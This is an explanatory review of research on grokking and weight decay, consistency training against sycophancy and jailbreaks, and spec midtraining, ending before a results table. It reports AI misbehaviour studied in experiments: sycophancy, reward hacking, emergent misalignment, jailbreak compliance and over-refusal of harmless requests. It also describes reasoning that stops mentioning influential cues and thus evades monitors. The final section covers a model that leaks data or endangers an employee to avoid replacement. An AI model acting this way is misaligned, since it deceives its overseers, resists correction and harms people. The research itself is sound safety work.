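The delay also depends on the size of the starting weights. In *lazy training*, a network fits the data by only slightly adjusting its initial features, which are the quantities it computes internally from its inputs. In *rich training*, the features change substantially to suit the task.

The diagonal linear network that Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse shows that the two can lead to different rules. It multiplies each input by an effective weight, which is itself the difference between two products of weights. The effective weights can therefore start at zero however large the individual weights are. If every individual weight starts at α and training uses one example, (x₁, x₂), gradient descent with very small steps ends at the effective weights

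c sinh(νx₁) and c sinh(νx₂), with c = 2α²,

where ν takes whatever value makes the output correct. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is almost proportional to its input when the input is small but grows exponentially when it is large.

Suppose the example is (2, 1) and the target is 1. From α = 0.7, training ends with coefficients of about (0.40, 0.20), and no individual weight changes by much more than a fifth. From α = 0.02, it ends with about (0.49, 0.01), and the weights that carry most of the first input grow roughly 35-fold. Both networks fit the example, but the lazy one uses both inputs in proportion to their size, while the rich one relies almost entirely on the larger. On the new input (0, 1), the lazy network outputs 0.20 and the rich one outputs 0.01.

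Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute grokking to poor initial weights. If the weights start too large for the task, the network fits its training data lazily and learns useful features only later. They cite experiments in which scaling down the network's output removed this delay, both for a network that classified handwritten digits and for a transformer that learned modular addition.

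### What happens after the network fits its data

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, show mathematically how a network can leave its first solution without making more errors on the training data. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with weight decay of strength λ:

rate of change of w = −(gradient of F at w) − λw.

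Here w is the list of weights and F is the loss on the training examples. When λ is small, training has two phases:

1. The loss gradient dominates, and the weights reach almost the same solution as they would without weight decay.
2. The weights drift along the set of solutions that fit the data, towards a smaller norm (the overall size of the weights). This takes a time of about 1/λ.

The drift is possible because a large network usually has a continuous set of solutions that fit the training data equally well. The loss gradient cancels any part of the weight decay that would worsen the fit, and the rest moves the weights along this set. In the plain two-weight model, where both features equal the target in every training example, weight decay shrinks the difference between the weights while their sum stays close to 1.

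A small calculation shows how this can change answers on unseen inputs. Suppose a network has to fill in a two-by-two table of numbers. It knows three of the entries, all equal to 1, and has to supply the fourth, x. If it computes the table as the product of two matrices, the smallest weights that produce a given x have a squared norm of

2√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

This is about 4.5 for x = 0, exactly 4 for x = 1, and 6 for x = 2. All three tables match the known entries perfectly, but the table with x = 1 needs the smallest weights, so weight decay favours it.

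Boursier and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment, on a 20-by-20 table built from three underlying patterns. The network was trained on half the entries and fitted them quickly, but it got the other half wrong. Much later, as the norm of its weights fell, all but three of the patterns in its table faded and the missing entries became correct. The theorem guarantees only the drift towards smaller norm. The answers improved because small weights favour tables built from a few patterns, as this one was.

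Each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, and then adds the update from the data. If nothing in the data counteracts this decay for some component of the weights, that component shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, as in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, this takes about 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, it takes about 10,000.

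The delay is longer with AdamW, the optimizer that most of these transformer experiments use. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, found that the squared norm V fell about four times more slowly than the basic rate predicts. Their formula for the delay between memorizing and generalizing is

delay ≈ ln(V at memorization / V at generalization) / (2κηλ),

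with κ of about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. If V has to fall tenfold, η = 0.001 and λ = 1 give a delay of about 4,800 steps. After setting the constants from one configuration, the researchers predicted the delays in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

The researchers also tested whether the shrinkage causes grokking by either freezing the norm or switching off weight decay once the networks had memorized their data. None of these six runs generalized, while all three unaltered runs did. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion hardly changes which answer gets the highest score, so the weights must also change direction. In the altered runs, the weights turned by only about 12 degrees, but generalization required roughly 47. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between norm and accuracy, but it comes from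 a few runs on one task.

### How leftover error builds new features

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain why the features keep changing after the network gets every training example right. Weight decay constantly pulls the outputs towards zero, so they never quite reach their targets. Suppose that scaling all the weights by some factor scales the output by that factor to the power D. With squared error and fixed features, the share of any component of the target that remains as error is

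Dλ / (Λ + Dλ),

where Λ measures how strongly changes in the weights can move the output in that component's direction, and λ is the decay strength on a matching scale. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, the error is about 2% of the target if Λ = 1 but 50% if Λ = 0.02. The error is therefore largest in the parts of the task that the current features represent badly. According to the theory, this error makes the missing features grow, while weight decay shrinks them. If the growth wins, the network eventually starts to answer unseen inputs correctly.

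In this account, the training signal matters more than one might expect from the drift towards smaller norm. The labels continue to shape the features after the network has answered every training example correctly, but only because weight decay keeps the error from reaching zero. The two theories are compatible because Boursier and colleagues consider the limit of very weak decay, in which the leftover error becomes negligible and the drift very slow.

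Pracher and colleagues tested their predictions on addition modulo 23 by training small fully connected networks on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and decay strengths, for 24,000 steps each. The results fell into several regions:

- When the product ηλ was small, the networks memorized the training data and ran out of time before they could generalize.
- With intermediate settings, they grokked, and the delay was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ).
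- When decay was too strong, they could not build the features they needed to generalize. Even stronger decay prevented them from fitting the training examples.
- When the learning rate was very high, training became unstable.

A 42 × 45 grid of transformers showed a similar pattern, although transformers do not meet the theory's assumption about scaling. The researchers fitted the boundaries between regions to the results, so the grids support the predicted shapes of the boundaries but do not test their exact positions. The timing alone can't show that networks learned new features, because linear models with fixed features can also have delays proportional to 1/(ηλ). Separate evidence of feature learning comes from a network trained on addition modulo 97. Its features became more periodic between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and for much of that time its training accuracy had already levelled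 off.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured how much weight decay a transformer needs to learn modular addition within a fixed training time. Few transformers generalized with a decay strength below about 0.016. At 0.1 nearly all did, after an average of 1,090 passes through the data, and at 2 they needed only 83. At 10, the attention heads ended up with the same pattern and the networks failed. The minimum also depended on architecture, and was about 0.051 for a fully connected network, 0.037 for an LSTM and 0.014 for Mamba.

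Networks that learned the general rule did not always keep it. When Verma continued training 20 transformers for 20,000 passes, four of them lost their accuracy, even though the data and settings stayed the same.

### When one setting changes several others

In many studies of initial scale, researchers multiply a network's output by a constant α, called the readout scale, and treat training as lazier when α is larger. With squared error and plain gradient descent, multiplying the output by α makes the gradient about α² times as large, so they divide the learning rate by α² to keep the steps the same size.

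*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows that this correction causes problems with AdamW. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which already cancels most of the effect of α, so dividing the learning rate as well makes the steps too small. It also weakens weight decay, because common implementations of AdamW multiply the decay strength λ by the learning rate. For example, with α = 10 and λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.00001, and weight decay takes 100,000 steps instead of 1,000 to shrink an unused component by a factor of e. The network would then grok much later even if its features were no lazier.

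Singh and colleagues found that transformers with a larger readout scale generalized later with the correction but sooner with a fixed learning rate. They attribute this to the softmax, since multiplying the scores by a larger number makes the probabilities more extreme. The features also changed throughout training, including before the networks generalized, so grokking in these transformers was not a simple switch from lazy to rich training. The same problem may affect the transformer result that Nam and colleagues cite, but it does not affect experiments that use squared error and plain gradient descent.

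The position of the normalization step also changed the delay. Transformers generalized fastest when normalization came just before the fully connected layers. When the researchers normalized only the inputs that determine the attention weights, the network had not generalized after 10,000 passes. The four main designs all ended with periodic features like those that Nanda and colleagues found, so in this case architecture changed how soon the networks found the general rule but not the kind of rule they found.

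### How weight scales carry pretraining into fine-tuning

The scale of the weights can also determine how much pretraining influences later training. Anguita and colleagues analyze a diagonal linear network that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. Between the two stages, they reset the network so that it outputs zero on every input, but keep first-layer weights whose sizes depend on what it learned. Two networks with different pretraining therefore behave identically when fine-tuning begins.

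They can still learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data. If the two layers start pretraining at the same size and the second layer restarts at zero, the constant c in the sinh formula takes a separate value for each feature:

c′ = c(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)),

where β is the effective weight that the feature had after pretraining. A feature with a larger c′ is easier for fine-tuning to use.

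Suppose pretraining gave the first feature a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1, and fine-tuning uses the earlier example, (2, 1) with target 1. If all the weights started at 0.02 before pretraining, c′ is 0.0016 for the first feature and about 1 for the second. Fine-tuning then ends with feature weights of about (0.004, 0.99), whereas training without pretraining ended at (0.49, 0.01). If the weights started at 0.7, pretraining changes the result only from (0.40, 0.20) to (0.38, 0.23). So the initial scale before pretraining affects how much the rule learned in a later stage depends on what was learned in pretraining.

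The balance between the layers matters too. Anguita and colleagues identify four kinds of fine-tuning:

| What fine-tuning favours | Conditions that lead to it |
|---|---|
| A few features, whether or not pretraining used them | Almost all of the initial weight in the second layer, which restarts near zero |
| Pretrained features, with the work spread among them | Small weights overall, with more of the weight in the first layer |
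| All features about equally | Very large weights overall, or a second layer that restarts with large weights |
| A few features, mostly ones that pretraining used | Small weights overall and an intermediate balance between layers |

No setting can make fine-tuning both rely fully on pretrained features and be as selective as possible about which features it uses. The best setting depends on how much the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks have in common.

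To test the theory on a more realistic network, the researchers pretrained an 18-layer image classifier on 98 image categories and fine-tuned it on two others. They repeated this with 50 random choices of categories. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on new pictures from the two fine-tuning categories, and larger weights throughout the network reduced it. The individual settings did not always rank as expected, but those differences were not statistically significant.

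This suggests one way later training could select from what pretraining built. It also shows that a network's behaviour before fine-tuning may not reveal which rule fine-tuning will produce. But a feature in the theory is a single input to a linear model, so it is much simpler than a language model's representation of a character or motive.

### How far the arithmetic results reach

Networks can grok without weight decay when they learn to classify. The usual classification loss never reaches zero, so its gradient keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every training example correctly, and these changes can favour a more general rule. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir note that this transition tends to be later and less sharp than with weight decay. They know of no case of grokking without weight decay in regression, where a network must match exact numbers and the gradient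 is zero once it does.

Weight decay does not always lead to the smallest weights. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks with small initial weights can settle on a solution that uses few neurons but has a larger weight norm than necessary.

Stronger regularization towards small weight changes could also make broad misalignment more likely. When researchers fine-tuned a language model on bad medical advice, a broadly misaligned solution reached a lower loss, for the same size of weight change, than one misaligned only in its medical advice. In a similar experiment on financial advice, changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a better-behaved model at the same loss.

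Modular arithmetic is unusually well suited to grokking. The network in Nanda and colleagues' experiment saw the same set of about 3,800 examples thousands of times, and it could either memorize a long list of answers or learn a short calculation. Verma limits the conclusions to small models that learn modular arithmetic. Helping the user and seeking reward are both general strategies, and nobody has measured which of them a language model can carry out with smaller weights. Researchers could test whether regularization affects values by training copies of a language model on the same data with different weight decay strengths and initial scales, then comparing their honesty at equal training loss.

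## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues

A chatbot that answers a factual question correctly may change its answer if the user mentions favouring a wrong one. The user's remark is an irrelevant cue, and researchers call giving way to it sycophancy. Designers have no symmetry to build into the model that would prevent this, so developers can use *consistency training*, which trains a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it responds to the same prompt without it. Researchers can apply this training to either the model's outputs or its internal activations. Comparing the two is the most direct test so far of whether training a language model's outputs also makes its internal states invariant to the cue.

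### Two ways to train on a pair of prompts

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared the two methods. Both use pairs of prompts: a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue to it. Output training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, has three steps:

1. The original model answers the clean prompt. Call its answer y.
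2. The model reads the wrapped prompt, and the algorithm computes the probability it gives to y.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make y more probable.

With θ for the current weights, the loss is

−log p_θ(y | wrapped prompt).

This is a form of data augmentation in which the model's own answer serves as the label.

Activation training compares what happens inside the network while it reads the two prompts. It uses the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token that every layer reads and adds to:

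1. The original model reads the clean prompt, and the algorithm records the residual stream at every layer.
2. The model in training reads the wrapped prompt, and the algorithm records the same quantities.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the second set of numbers closer to the first.

The loss is

average over layers l and shared tokens t of ‖h_θ(l, t, wrapped) − h_θ₀(l, t, clean)‖²,

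where h is the residual stream and θ₀ stands for the original weights. The shared tokens are the ones that both prompts end with. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching activations at every position, but training became unstable.

For example, the clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and the wrapped version might begin with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" If the original model answers B to the clean prompt but gives B a probability of only 30% after the user's remark, the output loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If training raises that probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.11.

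Activation training compares the model's activations on the two prompts and does not use its answer. Both prompts end with the whole question, so the comparison is made at each token of the question. The activations differ because attention carries information from the user's remark into those tokens. If the activations at one token and layer were (1.0, 2.0) for the clean prompt and (1.4, 1.7) for the wrapped one, the difference would add 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 to the sum before averaging. If training removed every such difference, the first word of the answer would have the same probabilities in both cases. Later words could still be affected, because the model can attend to the remark as it writes.

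Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B on clean prompts and copied them into the same model as it read the wrapped ones. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations at a single middle layer raised the figure to only 65%. So if training could make the activations match throughout the prompt, it would remove most sycophancy.

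### Similar behaviour, different activations

The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which each model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Before | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
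| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, had less sycophancy to remove, and only output training made a clear difference to it.

Output training had a large lead on jailbreaks. For these experiments, Irpan and colleagues used only training pairs in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent, were:

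| Test | Before | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

Part of that lead came from refusing more in general. The harmless requests in these tests were chosen because they look harmful, so the fall in the share answered would be smaller in ordinary use. Gemini tended to refuse flatly after output training, whereas after activation training it explained its refusals more and sometimes seemed to comply without giving any dangerous information.

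Irpan and colleagues then used sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B to check whether each method also achieved the other's goal. Activation training hardly reduced the output loss. Output training increased the distance between activations, even though it reduced sycophancy as much as activation training did. The output-trained model had learned to give the same answers to the two prompts without processing them more similarly.

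The distance may overstate the difference, though. The activation loss compares the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt with the original model's activations on the clean one. Any general drift in the activations during fine-tuning would increase the distance, even if the trained model handled both prompts identically. The squared distance also counts differences that don't affect later layers. A better measure would compare the trained model's activations on both prompts.

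### Where the corrections act

Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a fully connected step, which processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a version of consistency training for each step. One matches the attention weights on the two prompts, and the other matches the values inside the fully connected step. The paper compares both versions with Irpan and colleagues' two methods on five models.

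Gautam and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the chance that a model would choose the suggested answer. After output training, an average of 78% of this effect remained, compared with 4% after training on the residual stream, 19% after training on the fully connected step and 2% after training on attention. Irpan and colleagues had found a near tie. Some of the difference may be because Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters, while Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights directly.

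A model can become almost invariant to one kind of cue and remain sensitive to another. The large gains didn't carry over well to a second sycophancy test, in which 50% would mean no sycophancy. The models averaged 90% before training and 78% to 84% after it, depending on the kind of training. The ranking reversed on Gemma 3 27B, where output training reduced the score from 92% to 46% and residual-stream training only reduced it to 81%.

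To see what training had changed, the researchers recorded Gemma 3 4B's activations just before it answered 300 prompts containing a wrong suggestion. For each method, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaged the differences to get a direction of change. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

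In a middle layer, the directions produced by the three internal methods had average similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another, although each method trained on a different quantity. The direction produced by output training had a similarity near zero with these, and between −0.22 and −0.45 in a deeper layer. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce the shared direction. Copying a single middle-layer activation from an internally trained model into the original model recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy on questions where training had corrected a sycophantic answer.

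All four methods act through the middle of the network, but output training makes a different change there from the other three. When the researchers added any method's direction to the original model, the model's answers changed. When they then cancelled the resulting shift in the residual stream at a later middle layer, almost all of that effect disappeared. This was true of output training too, so it did not just adjust the last step before the answer.

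In this study, output training barely worked on Gemma 3 4B, reducing the effect of the cue only from 43.6 to 41.8 percentage points. That model's direction may differ from the others partly because it had not learned to ignore the cue. Repeating the analysis on models that resist the cue equally well would test this explanation.

Output training did better than the internal methods on faults that develop over a conversation. Gemma 3 27B writes increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its work. Output training almost eliminated this, while all three internal methods made it worse. Gautam and colleagues recommend internal methods only where each token affected by the cue has a clean counterpart to match, which is not the case in a long series of replies.

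Output training can also generalize beyond the exact wording used in training. Developers can limit emergent misalignment by fine-tuning with a system prompt that openly asks for the bad behaviour, but restoring that prompt later can bring the misalignment back. Gautam and colleagues trained the model to give the same answers with the prompt as it had given without it. The average rate of misaligned answers across three models fell to 2% or less, and paraphrases of the prompt no longer had much effect either.

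Training a model to resist one kind of pressure can make it more vulnerable to another. The version of Gemma 3 27B trained to stay calm under rejection complied with 87% of harmful requests in a jailbreak test, up from 49%. It had probably learned to keep engaging with the user whatever happened, even when it should have refused.

### What separates refusing from complying

Training on attention assumes that cues do harm by drawing attention away from the request. Gautam and colleagues tested this on models that had not had consistency training. The models did attend to the added text, but about equally whether they went on to refuse or comply. A large internal difference between two prompts may therefore not affect whether the model refuses.

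The researchers sampled 100 responses to one harmful prompt and tried to predict from activations early in each response whether the model would comply. A linear classifier did this well for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but less well for Mistral 7B. The information was clearest in Llama's later layers and in Gemma's early and middle layers, so the two models seem to decide whether to comply at different depths.

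Switching off a few chosen attention heads made the models comply less often with harmful requests and left their responses to harmless ones almost unchanged. Weakening or strengthening the same heads instead had small, inconsistent effects. Refusal therefore depends on identifiable parts of the network, but small adjustments to attention cannot control it. Running the same tests on models given output training and models given activation training would show whether the two methods produce refusals through different mechanisms.

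### When a model stops mentioning the cue

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes mention a cue, for example by noting that the user prefers B. These mentions help anyone who monitors the reasoning, but output training discourages them because the model learns to reproduce a response to the clean prompt, which contains no cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether models stop mentioning cues that still influence them.

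They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on questions accompanied by someone's argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on much harder questions with six kinds of cue, five of which were new. To find cases where the cue had an influence, they selected questions where adding it had switched the model's answer to the suggested one. On these questions, both models mentioned the cue much less often after output training, both for the cue used in training and, on average, for the new ones.

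A control group trained on the same kind of data with no cue in either prompt kept mentioning cues about as often as before, so the consistency training caused the decline. On gpt-oss-20b, output training made the model harder to monitor without reducing the average influence of the new cues.

Imran and colleagues offer an alternative that trains only on the final answer. It samples many responses to each version of a question and compares how often the model gives the suggested answer. Let p be that rate with the cue and p_ref the rate without it. Let T be 1 if a particular response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. The reward for a response to the version with the cue is

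−(p − p_ref)(T − p).

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes cue-following rarer. As the two rates approach each other, the rewards shrink toward zero. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, so the model can mention the cue and then disregard it.

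On new kinds of cue, this *rate matching* reduced cue-following as much as output training did in Llama, and more than output training did in gpt-oss-20b. Neither model mentioned the new cues significantly less often afterward, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less. The method needed only 64 questions instead of about 2,000, but it used more compute overall because it sampled 128 responses to each version of a question.

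The researchers sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so some of the switches they counted must have happened by chance rather than because of the cue. They also counted any reference to the cue as a mention, including oblique ones that a real monitor might miss. Rewarding only outcomes doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, because innocent-looking reasoning may tend to precede the rewarded answers and be reinforced along with them.

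### When the clean answer is the problem

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when it doesn't. They applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Each model had 7 billion to 70 billion weights and one of four faults: reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy, or reliance on a misleading feature of restaurant reviews.

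Two of the methods were output training and activation training. Each entry in the table is the average change in a fault's rate, in percentage points, over 20 runs.

| Fault | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading feature | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

In the other five methods, the model generates its own new training answers, for instance by choosing the most confident of three attempts or revising a first draft. These methods had smaller effects, but the pattern was similar. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, sycophancy usually rose, and reliance on the misleading feature showed no overall trend.

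The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who used the same two methods to reduce it. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier study began with models whose clean answers were mostly sound. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the clean answers they learned to copy were often sycophantic too. A comparison of Llama models fits this explanation: consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained versions but had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani's example of a training pair fits less well, because its clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and includes no opinion for the model to agree with. However, the sycophantic models may have learned to open with praise and agreement whatever the question.

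Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one attempt to the next and strengthens consistent ones. The reward hacks in their data took many forms, while the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, the KL divergence between their answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

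Choosing among several answers could also strengthen a fault. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and the model is always more confident in those. Picking the most confident of three would then give a sycophantic answer 87.5% of the time, because all three would be sound only 12.5% of the time. If confidence were unrelated to sycophancy, the rate would stay at 50%. Africa and Mani found that scores were usually only weakly related to misbehaviour, and that using one answer without selection often worked as well as choosing among many.

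They therefore attribute most of the effects to a general shift in the data, since the answers a model generates itself differ from those it learned the fault from. As a control, they trained models on a single answer to each prompt, with no selection or revision. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged, so they conclude that selection raises sycophancy. But output and activation training also raised sycophancy, and they involve no selection, so the explanation is still incomplete.

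Consistency training had another side effect, which was to increase compliance with harmful requests. On a separate test of this compliance, scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. Reward hacking decreased, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the increase in compliance.

### How models come to follow cues

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that models' tendency to follow cues mostly appears after pretraining, so consistency training may not have to undo much that pretraining taught. They gave seven kinds of cue to the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models, and counted how often a cue changed a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested.

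| Model | Pretrained version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Qwen is a clear exception. Its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This may have taught Qwen the habit early, but Gupta and colleagues could not test that.

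Raw counts of switched answers could mislead, because a switch counts only if the model answers correctly without the cue. The developers of OLMo 2 released versions from several stages of training, which allowed a fairer comparison. Among questions the model answered correctly without a cue, adding one changed 5.3% of answers after pretraining and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Most of the increase in this model came before any reinforcement learning.

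Gupta and colleagues also looked in the activations for the tendency to follow cues. For each kind of cue, they took the average activations on prompts where the tuned model followed the cue and subtracted the average on prompts where it resisted. The resulting direction predicted which new prompts would sway the model. Subtracting it from the activations corrected between 7% and 20% of the answers that cues had made wrong, while preserving at least 90% of the answers that were already correct. In the pretrained versions other than Qwen, activations distinguished the two kinds of prompt only faintly once the researchers controlled for question difficulty.

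Pretrained models may resist cues only because they have not yet learned to respond much to what a user says. Instruction tuning teaches a model to use the information in its prompt, and cue-following could be a by-product of this. Gupta and colleagues don't rule this out, but they found separate directions for different cues. A user's suggestion and a wrong answer attributed to the model itself both push the model towards a particular option, yet in Llama their directions had a cosine similarity of −0.25. This may partly explain why training a model to ignore one cue often fails to protect it from others.

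The researchers tested only single-letter answers, with no written reasoning. A small trial with reasoning suggested that the directions are much weaker in that case and mostly unrelated to the ones found without it.

These findings complicate the view that later training selects from what pretraining built. Four of the five models hardly showed this disposition before fine-tuning on demonstrations, and developers presumably did not intend to teach it. The demonstrations rewarded attention to the user but did not specify which of the user's remarks should affect the answer.

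### Rewarding the same judgement in every format

Consistency training can also work through rewards. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on groups of prompts that express the same intention in different forms. Some were "anchors", the paper's term for multiple-choice or true-or-false questions that a program can mark reliably. Others called for free-form answers, which another language model had to judge.

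A developer might penalize the squared gap between the average rewards on the two kinds of prompt. If the model earned 0.9 on anchors and 0.5 on free-form prompts, the penalty would be 0.16. But training could reduce this penalty by making the model worse on the anchors. Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating the anchor score as a fixed target:

penalty = (free-form reward − anchor reward, held fixed)².

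The penalty can then affect only the free-form answers. If they score below the anchors, the penalty encourages the well-rewarded ones. If they score suspiciously far above the anchors, it discourages them, since the model may have learned to exploit the judge.

The researchers counted a group of prompts as correct only if the model handled every version of the request properly. On safety prompts written differently from those in training, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got 13.7% of groups right. Adding the penalty with fixed anchors raised this to 60.8%, while a penalty that treated all versions alike lowered it to 8.8%. All three methods used the same groups of prompts, so variety in the training data can't explain the difference.

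This training rewarded only outputs, but the model's internal representations also changed. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from the final hidden state for each version of a request to the average for its group. The mean distance was 86.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 71.5 with the penalty. The model therefore represented different wordings of a request more similarly, though still far from identically. Distances also shrink if all activations become smaller, so a measure relative to the distance between unrelated requests would be more convincing.

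### What matching outputs says about the inside

Training on outputs moved the measured activations further apart in Irpan and colleagues' experiment, but brought internal states closer together in Wang and colleagues'. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule about whether training on outputs produces an internal invariance, and a developer who wants to know has to examine the particular model's internals.

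Researchers could do this with the directions that Gupta and colleagues found. After output training has taught a model to resist a cue, they could check whether the cue still shifts the model's activations along the old direction. If it does, the model has learned to counteract that shift later in the network. If it doesn't, training has changed something earlier. Two models with the same score on a sycophancy test could give different results on this check.

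A chatbot should be able to recall what a user believes, explain why the user is mistaken and mention a suggestion that might have swayed its answer, so it has to represent the cue somewhere. Making all the activations identical with and without the cue would therefore be the wrong goal. Developers need to keep the cue from affecting the choice of answer, which is harder to train for than matching all the activations and harder to verify than matching outputs.

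## Whether early training shapes dispositions that survive later training

Consistency training changes a model that already acts as an assistant. Developers can also intervene earlier, while a model is still learning from ordinary documents, hoping to change what it later learns from demonstrations and rewards.

The two-weight model shows how the order of the training data could matter. Let x₁ measure how affordable a product is and x₂ how American it is. One stage of training uses an example about cheese, (1, 1) with target 1, which does not separate the two features. Another stage uses an example about affordability alone, (1, 0) with target 0.6. The weights start at (0, 0), and each stage runs until the model fits that stage's example.

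| Schedule | Final weights | Output for an expensive American product, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability first, then cheese | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Cheese first, then affordability | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Both examples mixed together | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 |

The three schedules use the same two examples but lead to different weights because, once a stage ends, training no longer corrects the model's errors on that stage's example. If the model trains on both examples throughout, only one pair of weights fits them, and the order doesn't matter. Developers of language models usually train in separate stages, so their models are closer to those in the first two rows.

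### Two explanations of the same preferences

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a similar experiment on a language model, also involving cheese. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Developers usually teach the spec through demonstrations, which often fit several values. Before the demonstrations, Li and colleagues added a midtraining stage in which the model learns to predict synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons behind it.

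Researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons. One attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordable, accessible goods, and the other attributed it to attachment to American culture. They midtrained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

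The first model generalized to preferring cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second to taking more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results held on average over four training seeds. The documents themselves discussed these values, but they don't account for the whole effect, because models that went through midtraining and general instruction tuning without the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. The cheese conversations therefore strengthened the values, and the earlier documents affected which values they strengthened.

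According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and including both in the same documents was not enough. In the persona selection model, a training example favours whichever character would have produced it. The finding fits this model because the documents change which character that is.

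### From cheese to self-preservation

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a safety problem. In these tests, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Their spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges in ordinary conversation, with no tools or company emails.

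The researchers compared their method with the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on good answers together with written reasoning about the spec. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

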